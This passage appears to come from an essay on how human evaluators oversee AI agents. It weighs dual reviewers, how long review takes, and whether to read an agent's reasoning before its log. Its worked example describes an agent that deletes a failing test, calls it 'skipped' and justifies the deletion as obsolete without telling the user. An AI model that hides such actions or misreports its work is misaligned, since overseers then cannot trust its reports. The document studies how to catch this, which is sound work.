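The first evaluator gives the report a 30% chance of being honest and writes that the agent deleted a failing test without telling the user. The second gives it 75%. The agent's reasoning said "skipped", but the cited line showed a deletion, so the second evaluator also writes "deleted" and adds that the test was obsolete.

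The two evaluators agree that the agent deleted the test but disagree about whether the test was obsolete, as the agent claimed. The coordinator finds nothing in the log to support that claim and checks the code. If the tested feature still exists, the agent's excuse fails. If the developers had removed the feature, the agent had a good reason to delete the test, but the evaluators may still think the report should have mentioned the deletion.

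The line numbers revealed the first mistake without a second evaluator and took a few minutes. The second evaluator mattered only for "obsolete". It therefore makes sense to start with records that take little time and add people only where a mistake would be serious.

The whole procedure takes 120 minutes, twice as long as one reviewer takes to read everything. If the organisation used it for one case in ten, the average time per case would rise from 60 to 66 minutes. The procedure would still fail if both evaluators scrolled past the deletion. They would then probably both accept the report, and the coordinator would have no disagreement to investigate.

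### When the reasoning contains something the log lacks

The strongest objection to hiding the reasoning is that a problem may show up nowhere else. Suppose the agent had written that it would delete the test because it could not fix the bug. The log would show the same deletion, so an evaluator who read only the log might call it careless. One who also read the reasoning would see the motive and call the deletion deceptive. Reading the reasoning makes the overseer stricter in this case, and hiding it from everyone would protect the agent.

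The model's reasoning may also help overseers who can't judge the evidence on their own, as in the exam experiment. If neither evaluator can tell from the log whether a fix works, the organisation might do better to show both of them the reasoning and spend the extra hour running the code.

Dror and colleagues accept that some biasing information is necessary for the task, so their method delays it instead of withholding it. An overseer can likewise read the log before the model's reasoning, which takes little extra time when the log is short. When the log is long and the reasoning identifies the one file that matters, reading the log first may waste most of an hour. The overseer could then reasonably read the reasoning first, treat each claim as a lead to check, and go straight to that file.

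This works well for claims that someone can check, such as whether a feature still exists, but less well for claims about motives. If the agent admits that it meant to hide a bug, that is good reason to investigate. An innocent explanation deserves less weight, because an agent with something to hide could write the same words.
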